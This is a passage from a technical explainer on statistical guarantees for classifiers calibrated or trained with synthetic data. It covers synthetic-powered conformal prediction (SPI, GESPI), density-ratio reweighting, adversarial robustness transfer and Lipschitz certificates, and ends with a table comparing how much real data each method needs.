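Bashari and colleagues use β = 0.4 in their experiments, which gives a lower limit of only 55% even if the real and synthetic scores match perfectly. A smaller β raises this limit but widens the windows, which weakens the protection against bad synthetic data. At β = 0.02, the closeness bound can reach 93%, but the worst-case bound drops to 13/16, or 81%. Bashari and colleagues note that the β term covers an extreme case in which every real score falls outside its window. In their experiments, the useful guarantee comes from the worst-case bound.

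SPI was tested on 30 ImageNet classes, using a CLIP model as the classifier and 15 real photographs and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images per class. Calibrating each class on real photographs alone gave sets that contained all 30 labels, because a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration examples per class to rule out any label. Calibrating on synthetic images alone missed the target for some classes. SPI's coverage stayed within its bounds and its sets were smaller, even for Siberian huskies, whose synthetic images differed a lot from the real ones.

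The synthetic images do not raise the guarantee here. Without them, the largest of the 15 real scores would give the same 93.75% guarantee, and four more real photographs per class would give 95%. The synthetic images bring the actual coverage closer to 95% when they are good, and make it depend less on which 15 photographs someone collected.

### A version for any statistical test

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to a method called GESPI, which treats the underlying statistical procedure as a black box. It requires the user to choose an extra tolerance τ, the additional error rate that is acceptable if the synthetic data turns out to be bad. GESPI runs conformal prediction three times:

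- on the real examples, with an error rate of α,
- on the real examples, with an error rate of α + τ,
- on the real and synthetic examples together, with an error rate of α.

The final set consists of the labels that are in the real-data set at α and in at least one of the other two sets. It is therefore never larger than the real-data set at α and never smaller than the real-data set at the looser error rate. Its error rate is at most α + τ for any synthetic data. Bashari and colleagues also analyse a simpler version that omits the real-data run at α. This version's error rate is at most α plus the smaller of τ and the total variation distance between the errors that the pooled procedure makes with actual synthetic data and with ideal synthetic data.

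With 15 real examples per class, α = 5% and τ = 2%, the real-data set at α contains every label, and the one at α + τ uses the largest real score as its threshold. GESPI's threshold is the higher of the pooled threshold and the largest real score. This is almost the same rule as SPI's, so the two methods perform similarly in this setting. A τ below 1.25 points would leave every label in the set.

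For Siberian huskies, calibrating only on images generated by FLUX gave about 60% coverage against a target of 95%, although the images look realistic. The distance between the real and synthetic scores for that class must therefore be at least about 0.35. GESPI's guarantee of 93% still held. For magpies, the FLUX images were good. Calibrating only on the 15 real photographs at the looser error rate met its target on average, but coverage fell as low as 60% in individual runs. Adding the FLUX images kept GESPI's coverage close to 95%, with much less variation.

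GESPI also works for hypothesis tests, including tests of a classifier's error rate. Suppose we want to show with 100 held-out real examples that the error is below 10%. An exact test at the 5% level succeeds if the classifier makes at most four mistakes, and one at the 7% level succeeds if it makes at most five. With four or fewer mistakes, GESPI concludes that the error is below 10% from the real data alone. With five, it also requires the pooled real and synthetic data to pass at the 5% level. With six or more, the test fails regardless of the synthetic data, so synthetic data can only change the result when the real data falls just short of passing at the 5% level.

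### Reweighting the synthetic examples

Real inputs are often easy to collect even when real labels are not. If P and G share a label rule and G covers P, weighting each synthetic example by the density ratio w(x) makes the average loss under G equal the risk under P. A detector trained on equal numbers of real and synthetic inputs can estimate these weights. If it gives x a probability d of being real, w(x) is about d/(1 − d). Correia and Louizos note that the exact weights also restore conformal coverage under covariate shift.

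Large weights make the synthetic sample less informative. If overripe papayas again make up 10% of the real distribution and 0.1% of the synthetic one, the variation in the weights makes 10,000 synthetic examples about as informative as 925 equally weighted ones. If a detector separates real from synthetic inputs almost perfectly, as it does for the recent image generators, nearly all of the synthetic images get weights close to zero and a few dominate the average.

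Reweighting cannot repair a region that the generative model misses, because there are no synthetic examples there to weight. If overripe papayas are 10% of real papayas and the model never produces them, the exact weights of the synthetic examples average 0.9 instead of 1. This shortfall could reveal the problem, but people usually rescale the weights to average 1, which hides it. Conformal prediction also gives the new input a weight. For an overripe papaya that weight is infinite, so with exact weights the prediction set contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

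Correia and Louizos avoid estimating density ratios by working with the scores directly. For an unlabelled input, we don't know the true label's score, but we can compute the scores of all possible labels, and the true one lies between the smallest and the largest. This gives an upper bound on the coverage gap, averaged over all targets, and they choose the calibration weights that minimise it. The method reduced the gap in tests on corrupted ImageNet photographs and wildlife camera images. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and choosing weights to reduce it improves coverage but doesn't guarantee that coverage reaches the target.

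### Does robustness transfer as accuracy does?

Some guarantees concern small changes to the input, such as pixel changes an adversary chooses to make a classifier fail. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) measure a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest input it labels wrongly. They prove that, if P and G have the same class proportions, its robustness under P and under G differs by at most the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic inputs within each class, averaged over classes.

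The proof pairs each real input with a synthetic one of the same class. If the classifier misclassifies an input at distance r from a synthetic heron, and the paired real heron is a distance d away, then it makes an error within r + d of the real heron. The same holds with real and synthetic swapped. Unlike the Wasserstein bounds on accuracy, this bound needs no limit on how fast the classifier can change, because a classifier that is right on synthetic images but wrong on nearby real ones is fragile on the synthetic images.

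The experiments are also more favourable than those on ordinary accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to resist small pixel changes, using a million images from one of seven generators and no real ones. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 test images ranged from 32.4% to 53.1%, depending on the generator, against 48.7% after training on the 50,000 real images. The best generator, a diffusion model, beat the real data, but it had learned from the real training set and supplied 20 times as many images. A small detector could separate all seven generators' images from real ones almost perfectly. When an adversary could alter the images first, the resulting measure ranked the generators in the same order as the accuracy of the networks trained on their images.

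Certified robustness is a stronger property because it covers every change to the input up to a given size, not just the attacks that someone tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to certify a network whose class scores change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The prediction cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by L·√2. This certificate depends only on the network and the input, so it holds even if the network was trained on synthetic data. It shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so a held-out test is still needed to estimate the share of real inputs that the network labels both correctly and stably.

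Synthetic data has raised this share considerably. In *LipNeXt* (2026), a network with 256 million parameters gave correct and certified predictions for 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255 after training on real images, and for 79.2% after diffusion images were added. At three times the radius, the share rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues report that the gains grow only logarithmically with the number of images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), Huang, Chen and Lin raised one network's ImageNet accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3% by adding four million synthetic images, though without a certificate.

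### How much real data each method needs

The table compares the methods for a 95% confidence level or coverage target.

| Method | Real examples | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test of one classifier | 10,000 labelled | The error rate to within 1.4 points |
| Held-out choice among ten classifiers | 1,000 labelled | All ten error rates to within 5.5 points |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 19 labelled | Sets that contain the true label at least 95% of the time |
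| SPI, or GESPI with τ = 2% | 15 labelled, plus synthetic | At least 93.75%, however bad the synthetic data |
| Calibration on synthetic data alone | None | 95% minus an unknown distance between the scores |
| Reweighted synthetic calibration | Unlabelled only | 95%, if the label rule is shared, G covers P and the weights are exact |
| Robustness certificate | None | A prediction, right or wrong, that small changes cannot alter |

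A held-out test on 15 real examples would have a margin of error of 35 percentage points. Conformal methods can work with so few because they can enlarge the prediction sets to make up for the classifier's mistakes. But a set that lists all seven types of skin lesion meets any coverage target without helping a doctor, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage. Measuring set size requires only unlabelled real inputs.
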